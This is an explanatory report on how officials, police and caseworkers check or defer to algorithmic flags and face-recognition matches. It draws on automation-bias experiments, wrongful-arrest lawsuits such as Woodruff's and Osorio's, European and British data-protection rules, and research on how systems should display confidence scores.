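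Officials may accept a wrong flag because they agree with it and so see no need to check it. Child welfare teams in Colorado, for example, questioned only the scores that surprised them. Selten and colleagues also cite case studies, including one by Snow from 2021, in which officials weighed a system's output against their own knowledge rather than simply accepting it.

People may also follow a system's advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype or other prior belief, which is called *selective adherence*. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for this in an experiment about teachers. Participants imagined sitting on a Dutch school board and chose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher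 with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

In one version all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames, and in another the teacher with the lowest score had the common Moroccan surname El Amrani. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. If names made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance in about one in 12 such experiments.

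The evidence is weaker still for advice from a computer. Among participants who believed an algorithm had produced the score, the figures were 11.6% for the Moroccan name and 10.6% for the Dutch one. Most of the overall gap came from participants who believed human consultants had produced it, where the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. The difference between these two groups of participants could also be due to chance.

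Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, and the pattern reversed. Among those of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had selected applications for checking with an algorithm that took nationality into account. Officials had wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros.

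The scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may also have wanted to look fair in a survey from a panel linked to the government. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how long any change lasted. The scandal also shows that human checks can fail in the way selective adherence predicts. Staff reviewed the flagged applications by hand, but the Dutch data protection authority found that their individual investigations were discriminatory too.

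### Why did most people override the teacher's score?

The same three studies seem to contradict the experiments with faces. Between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, and few followed the score.

| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
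| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more often than a human expert. The two kinds of research agree on this, since Howard and colleagues' volunteers were swayed equally by both sources. The civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than the expert, but the difference was smaller, and possibly due to chance, among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms.

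The effects may also be similar in size. A wrong "same" label led Howard and colleagues' volunteers to accept about six more pairs in every 100. In the teacher experiment, 5% to 12% of participants followed the low score and dismissed the teacher with the best written evaluation. The score probably influenced most of them, because hardly anyone would have dismissed that teacher if there had been no scores. This is a guess, since every participant saw scores.

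The much larger effects in Fysh and Bindemann's later experiments are probably partly due to the task. Unfamiliar faces are hard to compare, and a person who is unsure has little evidence to weigh against a label. A written evaluation that praises a teacher is easy to understand and is separate evidence from the score. The students also learned to rely on the labels over 140 pairs of faces, while participants made only one decision about the teachers and had no chance to learn to rely on the score.

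This suggests that officials will find it easier to override a flag when the evidence against it is clear and comes from another source. The naviHealth employees who saw that patients needed daily infusions had such evidence, and they said they tried to override the predicted discharge date.

Participants who overrode the score may have been wrong to do so. The researchers told them that it predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy, which, if true, was a strong reason to follow it. Because the teachers were imaginary, no outcome could show who had chosen well. Participants also had nothing to lose, and someone who really had to defend dismissing a popular teacher, or keeping one who later failed, might choose differently.

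### Can training make people better judges of a system?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice moved someone from a correct answer or failed to move them from a wrong one.

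The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, so training is a plausible reason. But the academy also selects its students, and the questions were close to their future work. The researchers had also surveyed the public separately, for an earlier study. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to receive the training before others and compare the two groups.

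Cadets can learn when a system tends to fail, but even if the training works, it may not help them compare faces. The passport staff White and colleagues tested were no better at this than students.

### From a screen to a street stop

That result for passport staff also suggests that students and online volunteers are reasonable stand-ins for many officials in studies of how well people compare faces. They are poorer stand-ins in studies of whether officials act on their doubts. A student who rejects a label faces no consequences, whereas an officer who releases a wanted man may have to explain the decision, and workload and targets can discourage a clerk from checking at all.

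The experiments also contain far more wrong flags than officials using a good system will see. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how many errors officials would catch at work. But volunteers usually have only what is on the screen, whereas an official can ask a question, ring an employer or scan a fingerprint.

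None of these experiments tested a flag that contradicted a physical document. In the face studies, the photographs were the only evidence against the label. The teacher's written evaluation was more like a payslip or a nurse's note, but participants had no reason to think it was forged. An officer can nearly always find a reason to doubt a licence. Jager kept believing the match by supposing that Killinger had a friend at the licensing office, and the experiments included nothing equivalent to that step.

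A document can also make people too trusting. McCaffery and Burton, cited by Fysh and Bindemann, found that people accepted more mismatched faces when one of the photographs appeared in a passport frame. A passport and a system's "match", seen together, could therefore both draw an official towards accepting an impostor.

Researchers could run a closer test by giving working officers a face match, a licence in another name and the chance to phone the issuing office. They could vary how often the match was wrong and how often the licence was false, then record whether officers called and what they did with the answer. In a benefits office, they could randomly vary the accuracy of the suggestions caseworkers receive and, in some files, include a payslip that contradicts the suggestion. Some of those payslips would have to be fake, because otherwise caseworkers could get every case right by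 always believing the payslip.

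## What do employers and courts hold the official responsible for?

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, officials may have to explain to a supervisor or a court why they overrode a system. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility. Whether that protects them depends on which mistakes are discovered and who has to answer for them.

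### When is it safer to follow a flag?

Suppose a valid licence has cut the chance that a flag is right to 10%. Suppose also that the force disciplines one in five officers who release a wanted person, but only one in 100 who arrest the wrong person. Releasing the person then carries a 2% risk of discipline (a 10% chance of being wrong × a 20% chance of discipline if wrong), while arresting them carries a 0.9% risk (90% × 1%). An officer who cared only about avoiding discipline would release the person only if the flag was less than about 5% likely to be right.

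These figures are invented, and in some jobs they would favour overriding the flag. If a camera operator wrongly dismisses an alert, the mistake may never be discovered, whereas someone who is wrongly arrested knows about it and has reason to complain. Following a flag is safest for officials whose employer logs every override under their name and whose decisions mostly affect people who are unlikely to complain. Many benefits clerks fit this description better than police officers do.

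Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Officials in Telangana had to justify rejecting the system's prediction but not accepting it, and call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's agreement to close a case labelled mandatory. Some overrides are careless or biased, and a written explanation lets somebody check them. But it also takes time. If a clerk is expected to handle 30 cases a day at 15 minutes each, and each override takes another 15 minutes to write up, a clerk who rightly overrides the system in one case in ten will finish about 27 cases and look slower than a colleague who accepts every flag. Targets tied to the system's output, like those naviHealth's case managers described, put even more pressure on staff to agree with it.

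Some of the most direct evidence about blame comes from medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI system's advice to use the standard dose than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to use an unusual dose gave the doctor no similar protection.

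*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the system had missed it too. When the system had flagged the bleed but jurors also learned how often its flags were false, about half sided with the patient. An agency might therefore protect staff who reasonably override a flag by publishing the share of its flags that are correct.

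Both studies suggest that people judge a mistake more harshly if a system had advised against it. But neither doctor had a document that contradicted the advice, and a supervisor who knows the job may judge differently from a juror.

### Blaming the nearest person

Vagle notes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) that AI systems have no agency, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it tends to fall on the human closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009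 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots received much of the blame.

If Elish is right, following a flag is a poor defence, because the official gets the blame either way. Jager's case in Reno partly fits her argument, because he took full responsibility under oath despite having no training in face recognition. But he had more control than the idea of a crumple zone implies, since he could have checked Killinger against the other man's description. A case manager whose superiors had forbidden any departure from a predicted discharge date would have had much less control.

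Ben Green argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. He reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. He proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works, and submit the evidence to public review, before it adopts an algorithm.

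One reply is that people sometimes catch errors, as call workers in Allegheny County did, although they also overrode many correct labels. Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when no official checks at all. Both examples are compatible with Green's view that agencies should test oversight rather than simply remove it.

A harder problem for his proposal is that an agency can change its procedure after the test. Reviewers could reasonably have approved HMRC's child benefit pilot, but the national scheme then used temporary staff and left the payroll check until the end. An approval would have to cover who does the checking and when, as well as the software.

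### What happens to an officer who breaks a "lead only" rule?

Many police departments tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead. Whether officers obey depends partly on what happens when they don't. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a template policy for local police, states that it "does not enlarge an employee's civil liability in any way". Under that version, a breach could lead only to administrative action by the department. The League's revised template (2025) refers to internal discipline and criminal charges.

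This wording leaves enforcement largely to the employer, which may have been pleased with the arrest. A person arrested on a match alone could still sue for a breach of constitutional rights, but would need to prove more than a breach of the manual. In his *First Amended Complaint*, Dillon alleges that the officer who treated his match as near-certain was later promoted. Officers can be promoted for many reasons, but colleagues would be unlikely to conclude from this promotion that the rule mattered.

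Officers also may not know how to follow the rule. In a Cleveland murder case, both police employees involved in a face search testified that they had no training in the technology, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. An instruction to corroborate a match does little good if officers think a second look at the photographs counts as corroboration.

In the United States, a lack of training can shift responsibility from the officer to the city, but cities are not automatically liable when their officers violate someone's constitutional rights. The claimant has to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. This is why training has become so important in Killinger's case against Reno.

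Officers who lose such cases rarely pay the damages themselves. *Police Indemnification* (2014), Joanna Schwartz's study of 44 large American police jurisdictions, found that officers paid about 0.02% of the money that claimants received in civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. A lawsuit can still bring an officer years of worry and unpleasant testimony, but it is unlikely to ruin them financially.

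### When police rely on a wrong record

American courts have long ruled on arrests caused by database errors. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a computer in a Phoenix patrol car showed a warrant for Isaac Evans that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier. The officer arrested him and found marijuana. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs as evidence, reasoning that the officer had acted properly in relying on the record and that excluding them would not make court clerks more careful.

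The court extended this reasoning to mistakes by the police themselves in *Herring v. United States* (2009). A sheriff's office in Alabama still had a warrant for Bennie Herring in its database five months after a court withdrew it. Officers in the next county relied on the entry, arrested him and found drugs and a gun. The justices allowed the evidence by five votes to four because the error was isolated negligence. They said the result could differ if record-keeping was reckless or errors were systemic.

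Both rulings make it safer to follow a database flag, but they have limits. They decide whether prosecutors can use what the police found, so they don't help an innocent person who was carrying nothing illegal. The court did not consider, in either case, an officer who had seen a document that contradicted the record. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in *Evans* that police could not reasonably rely on a system that routinely led to false arrests and had no way of keeping its records accurate. That warning would apply more to the databases ICE used for its detainers than to a single clerical error.

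The Cleveland case went the other way. After a killing in February 2024, a Clearview AI search for a man in shop footage returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that police got a warrant to search Tolbert's home and found what they said was the murder weapon. They had not told the judge who issued the warrant about the face search.

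Another judge later held that a Clearview match was not probable cause and excluded the evidence. Prosecutors said the match was only one part of a larger investigation. The case was on appeal in April 2026, when NACDL (2026) filed a brief arguing that false statements in the warrant application justified the exclusion.

The match may have been correct, and excluding a murder weapon is a severe penalty for a badly written warrant application. But exclusion hurts the prosecution's case, so prosecutors have a strong reason to ask detectives where a name came from before it goes to a judge. The threat of exclusion gives an officer little reason to be careful when a trial is unlikely, as with a trespassing arrest at a casino.

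### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. According to the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a face search using petrol station footage had produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The carjacking victim then picked Woodruff from a photo line-up that used an eight-year-old picture of her. Officer LaShauntia Oliver wrote the warrant application, which a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

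Oliver saw the mistake as soon as she met Woodruff at the detention centre. The woman in the footage had not looked pregnant and had no visible tattoo, but Woodruff had a large rose tattooed on her right arm. Oliver called her superior, who told her to ask about Woodruff's alibi. Oliver said the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was no longer hers, and that she could not "just disregard the warrant".

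She then tried and failed to reach the prosecutor's office. At a hearing that day she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person, and the magistrate answered that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home that evening after about ten hours in custody, and went to hospital with contractions. The charges lasted until 7 March.

An official on the street can override a flag by letting someone go. Oliver could no longer do that, because eight people, including her, had helped turn the match into a warrant. Each of the others could reasonably assume that somebody else had checked. Two days after recognising the mistake, Oliver applied for Woodruff's phone records. She had said that she wanted to "clear her even more", but the request claimed probable cause and mentioned neither the pregnancy nor the tattoo.

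Woodruff sued Oliver, and Judge Judith Levy dismissed the case in August 2025. Under the precedents Levy applied, a valid warrant generally protects the officer who obtained it. The claimant can overcome that protection by proving that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate about something essential to the case for arrest.

Before applying for the warrant, Oliver had seen a police record that listed a tattoo on Woodruff's arm, and had seen no tattoo in the footage. Levy thought that Oliver might have been negligent in leaving this out of the application. But the record did not describe the tattoo, which could have been small, faded or hidden from the camera, so Levy found the omission neither essential nor reckless.

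Oliver had not known about the pregnancy. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have revealed it, but Levy found no legal duty to investigate further when an officer knew of nothing that pointed to innocence. This gives officers an awkward incentive not to visit, since they risk having to pay damages if they discover the pregnancy and hide it from the magistrate, but not if they never learn of it.

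The rule can be defended because judges cannot easily say how many alibis a detective should check before seeking a warrant, and investigations would slow down if every unexplored lead could end in a lawsuit. But in this case the police already had a lead. The man they had caught driving the stolen car told them that the woman in the picture was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. His friends list would have been evidence independent of the face search.

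Levy did not decide whether the face match had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had argued that it had, because the software picks out people who resemble the suspect. Levy called this argument compelling, but Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt it. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had *qualified immunity* anyway, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Nobody had shown her an earlier case on face recognition that would have warned Oliver.

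Woodruff's claims against the city had ended by agreement in November 2024, so when she lost her case against Oliver, she had no one left to hold responsible. Her lawyer said that he planned to appeal and that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, according to Insurance Journal. The case fits Elish's theory poorly, since neither the operator nor the organisation was held legally responsible.

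Detroit changed its rules anyway, after Woodruff's arrest and another case. Its police now need "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond a face match and a line-up identification before they can seek an arrest warrant. That standard is stricter than the one Levy applied to Oliver, and it directly addresses the mistake that led to Woodruff's arrest. It will matter only if supervisors reject applications that lack the extra evidence.

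### Why the detective in Kentucky did not get immunity

Alain Osorio had more success at an early stage of his lawsuit over the cheque fraud arrest in Kentucky. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, argued that no clearly established law prohibited what Osorio accused him of, but Meredith denied him qualified immunity for now.

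Meredith and Levy both sit under the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, so they were working with the same precedents. The facts and arguments explain much of the difference between their rulings. A witness had identified Woodruff, while Osorio alleges that Kilmer had nothing but the match. Woodruff's lawyer also declined to argue that face recognition had undermined the warrant. Levy ruled on evidence gathered over two years, whereas Meredith was deciding whether to dismiss a complaint. Judges generally assume at that stage that the claimant's allegations are true, so Kilmer may still win.

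In 2014, a federal appeals court in California had reached a similar result when it revived Denise Green's lawsuit over the misread number plate and left a jury to decide whether the police had acted reasonably. Officers who act on an unchecked machine reading have therefore been at some legal risk for years.

The ruling in Osorio's case may make it harder for other officers to claim they had no warning. One trial judge's decision does not bind another, but Levy quoted a precedent that allows judges in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, to consider the rulings of other courts in the circuit. A detective in those states who now arrests someone on a match alone has a weaker excuse than Oliver had.

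That detective could still try to satisfy the ruling with a line-up, but the witness may pick the same lookalike the software did. The rule would change police work more if judges asked whether the second piece of evidence could have been right when the first was wrong.

Meredith also found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Disclosure is also at issue in Dillon's case. Torpey reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (2026) that Dillon's lawyers filed a proposed new complaint on 30 November 2026. It alleges that police had contradictory face search results that the judge who signed the warrant never saw. A judge who sees only the search that produced Dillon's name has no reason to ask about the others.

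A duty to disclose is easier to enforce than a duty to investigate, because a court can compare the warrant application with the police file. But the duty to disclose applies mainly to detectives who have time to seek a warrant. Jager did not need one to arrest Killinger, and an immigration agent with a phone often doesn't seek one.

*Facing State-Created Danger in Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Washington Law Review article, proposes another route to compensation. It would treat careless use of face recognition as a danger the police created, under a doctrine that can make officials liable for exposing someone to harm. Claimants would still have to prove that the police did something to create the danger, not just that they failed to prevent it.

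### What the London judges left undecided

Shaun Thompson lost his case against the Metropolitan Police in April 2026, but the judges did not rule on how officers had treated his passport and bank cards. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had challenged the force's policy on live face recognition. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), their claim concerned only the version adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after officers stopped him.

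Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judges found the policy's limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and concluded that neither claimant's human rights had been breached. The policy allows cameras at crime and missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. It also has rules on who can go on a watchlist and who must authorise each operation.

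That conclusion addresses the case that Thompson and Carlo brought, and they did not ask whether the policy was proportionate. The limits the court examined mostly bind the commanders who plan an operation. Those limits do not specify how much weight an officer should give a passport, or when to stop asking for fingerprints. William Page, a law lecturer, adds on the media law blog Inforrm that the judges declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon.

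Page also reports that Thompson's brother, who was on the watchlist, was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers were therefore threatening to arrest the alleged victim. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, but an appeal on the same grounds would still be about the policy.

English courts can examine what an officer did with a document. When Pryor challenged the seizure of the borrowed car, the Court of Appeal had to consider the insurance certificate he had shown. A claim for false imprisonment could raise similar questions about a stop, because the police have to justify holding someone. Such claims are normally brought against the chief officer of the force, who pays any damages, so they may influence training and instructions more than they influence the individual officer.

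### When does a person's part in a decision count?

European data protection law addresses whether an official took part in a decision at all, rather than whether the official relied too heavily on a system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests.

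An organisation could try to escape the rule on automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

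The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency that buys risk scores and nearly always follows them. But the court didn't say what percentage of scores an agency would have to follow, and a high rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean that staff defer to the scores. They may change the inputs first, as some clerks in Polish job centres did. The police fall under a separate directive, which has its own rule on automated decisions.

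The SCHUFA ruling puts pressure on organisations rather than clerks. An agency might respond by adding a tick-box for staff or by giving them time to read the file. Only the extra time would help a claimant whose payslip contradicts the system's flag.

The AI Act is more specific about who does the checking. Besides the safeguards in Article 14, Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule would have helped in Reno, where the officer had authority but no training, and at naviHealth, where employees said they knew what was wrong but lacked the authority to act.

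The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and benefits were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A related rule in Article 5 has, since February 2025, barred police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because of a live face recognition match.

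Detroit's experience suggests that Article 14's requirement for two people to confirm a match may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. An analyst and a manager both endorsed the investigator's mistaken choice of Woodruff. Article 14 requires the confirmations to be separate, which should at least stop one reviewer from deferring to the other, but it does not require the second person to look at different evidence.

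Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Act gives people affected by such decisions the right to receive an explanation, put their case, have a person intervene and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also contains parallel rules for the police.

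Even before the Act, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, required reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must also weigh it against all the available information instead of approving it routinely, so a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly not meet the requirements.

HMRC's first national check on child benefit would be a closer case. Staff made the decision to suspend payments, but they did so before checking the payroll records. If an agency did the same under the new Act, a parent could argue that nobody had been meaningfully involved in the suspension. The agency could reply that suspension was only a first step and that staff judged the evidence afterwards. For a family that has already lost a month's money, the answer depends on whether the suspension itself counts as a significant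 decision.

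## How should a system show how sure it is?

British guidance requires reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation against all the other information they have, which is hard if they don't know how reliable the recommendation is. In experiments with faces, adding a number showing how sure the system is has rarely helped people notice that it was wrong.

### What does a number add to a label?

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In the first of three experiments, 94 students judged 192 pairs, a quarter of them without help. For the rest, they saw a real program's answer, either "match" in green or "mismatch" in red. The program was right about 93% of the time, but the researchers told the students that its accuracy was 95% for one block of pairs, 70% for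 another and unknown for a third.

The students did better with the program's answers than without them, except on the pairs the program got wrong, where they did worse. Knowing the program's supposed accuracy did not clearly help. Their average was highest when they were given no accuracy figure, although the differences between the three blocks could be due to chance. With the false figure of 70%, they did not do reliably better than without the program's answers, perhaps because they rejected more of the correct ones. Each block contained only three or four wrong answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on those.

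In the third experiment, 75 people saw labels for 160 pairs, with a similarity percentage added for half of the pairs. The percentage raised accuracy by about one point, and only where the program was right. But across all pairs, it made people more willing to call their answers definite.

The percentages were useful because most of the program's mistakes were close to its threshold. It labelled two faces a match at about 60% similarity or more, so "match, 62%" deserved far more doubt than "match, 95%". Kokje and colleagues don't mention explaining the threshold to participants, and people who don't know it may see 62% as well above half.

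Two other experiments also found no benefit. Carragher and Hancock added a similarity value to their simulated system's answers, but this did not improve people's accuracy. For a doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) tested 36 people with a system that labelled many pairs of the same person "different". They judged 55% of those pairs correctly with a dissimilarity score and 57% without one. Their trust in the wrong labels hardly changed either. The study may have been too small to detect a slight benefit, and Ng suggests that the brief instructions may not have been enough.

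### A score instead of a label

People may use a score better when no label accompanies it. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 10% of which were of different people. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then with the system's help. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and learned that 0.5 was the threshold. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

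Scores and labels improved accuracy by about the same amount. But people with scores changed their confidence less when the score was near the threshold, while people with labels changed theirs by about the same amount for every pair. Mueller and colleagues conclude that labels left people relatively overconfident about the pairs on which the system was least certain. The label group was also more inclined to answer "match", even before seeing the system's answer to the next pair, a habit that lets impostors through at a passport desk.

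A further 111 people who had no system leaned towards "match" about as much as the label group, so the labels may not have created this tendency and the scores may have reduced it. The researchers also ran the label and score groups as consecutive experiments, without assigning people to them at random.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score beside a label strengthens people's confidence in the label, whereas a score alone makes them evaluate the evidence. This would explain the different results, but none of these experiments tests it directly. The system in Mueller and colleagues' study made no mistakes, so the study can't show whether people given scores would reject a wrong match.

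Some systems in use show labels that have no firm basis. According to the Maine Latent Print Section's *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024), a manual for police fingerprint staff, the software puts "IDENT" and a green tick beside any result scoring above 3500. The manual calls this "a relatively arbitrary threshold".

### Should the screen hide scores and shuffle candidates?

A score can change how similar two faces look to the person comparing them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a robber's photograph and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. They randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. People then rated each candidate's similarity to the robber on a scale from 1 to 7. The candidate with a score of 98 was rated 4.2, the one with 90 was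 rated 3.6 and the one with 84 was rated 3.2.

The scores did not noticeably change whom people picked. Of the 110 who chose someone, 34.5% picked the candidate who scored 98, 31.8% the one who scored 90 and 33.6% the one who scored 84. With only 110 choices, the top score could still have had an effect of almost ten percentage points. More worryingly, about three-quarters of participants picked an innocent man instead of picking no one.

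Background information had a clearer effect. In a second task, 51% of those who chose someone picked the man whose entry mentioned similar past crimes, although the researchers had assigned the entries at random. The comparison between the tasks is uncertain because the first showed white men's faces and the second showed Black men's.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, added prepared lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints to the casework of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in a study. In some lists, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or last.

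Examiners spent longest on the true match when it was first on the list. When they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it if it was lower down. They also made most of their false identifications in the first two positions, sometimes when the true match was further down. The first experiment had only 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons, and 37 of them may have been slips such as clicking the wrong button. Prints near the top also tend to resemble the mark more closely, so position may not fully explain the other 12. Changing the scores affected examiners less than changing the order.

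These results suggest hiding the score and shuffling the list, but in Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers had shuffled the list. This did not happen in the third experiment. The examiners probably assumed that the shuffled lists were still in order of similarity, so neither experiment shows how examiners would use a list they knew was random. Dror and Wertheim thought it was too early to recommend a best practice. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, raise the same idea for the Dutch police and also call for more research.

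Hiding a score is at least more promising than telling staff to ignore it, since people in earlier experiments could not ignore labels. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Italian police's system returns 50 faces with a percentage beside each, and that officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages.

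Stewart and Kukucka propose showing the score only after the user has recorded a decision, and logging any change. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested similar designs, showing people the system's answer only on request or only if it differed from their own. People then followed fewer wrong answers but also disregarded more correct ones. Delay therefore suits a system whose flags are often wrong, but could cause more mistakes than it prevents when the system is right 99% of the time.

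Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, as some police do with eyewitnesses. But when Naser and colleagues asked 180 people to find a face in a list of 50, those who saw several faces at once made fewer false identifications if the person was not in the list. Participants studied the face for five seconds and then searched from memory, whereas an officer has both pictures on the screen, so the best layout for police is still uncertain.

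### How often have flags here been right?

Accuracy figures like those Kokje and colleagues gave their students cover all of a system's answers, but an official responding to a flag needs to know what share of flags are correct. That share depends on where the system is used as well as on the software. HMRC's child benefit flags were wrong for about 61% of flagged claimants nationally but 90% in Northern Ireland.

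A screen could show how often its flags are correct as a count, such as "Of the last 100 flags in this office, 39 were correct." People understand counts better than percentages that they have to combine. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, found that about 4% of people solved problems requiring this when the figures were probabilities and 24% when they were counts. Most people failed even with counts, which is a good reason to display the final figure instead of the numbers needed to calculate it.

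None of these studies tested whether a local count helps officials override only the flags that are wrong. A low count might lead them to dismiss correct flags too, as the students may have done when they believed the system was only 70% accurate.

Agencies would also have to find out which flags were correct. If they count a flag as correct whenever an official follows it, the system will look more accurate when officials defer to it. The screen should show how many flags nobody checked and give actual counts, because "none correct out of one", the railway police's record in June 2026, is much weaker evidence than "none out of 100".

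Forensic laboratories can convert a score into a likelihood ratio. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* describes methods for doing this with scores from fingerprint software, which developers designed mainly for selecting candidates. A specialist can multiply the odds based on other evidence by this ratio, but an officer on the street is unlikely to do that calculation.

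### Where did the record come from, and what is missing?

A date may be more useful on a database flag than a confidence score. A customer whose rental contract began in June can point out that Hertz reported the car stolen in March, and an officer who sees both dates has an obvious reason to call the company. But knowing when the warrant was entered would not have helped in the case of Isaac Evans, whose warrant a court had already cancelled. The officer needed to know when somebody last confirmed it with the court.

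The source and age of a record matter too. A label such as "Foreign birthplace, from a 2009 application" would suggest to an ICE officer that the person may since have become a citizen. In Allegheny County, access to the underlying records may have helped call workers catch wrong scores. The evidence for displaying a record's source and age comes from cases like these, not from trials.

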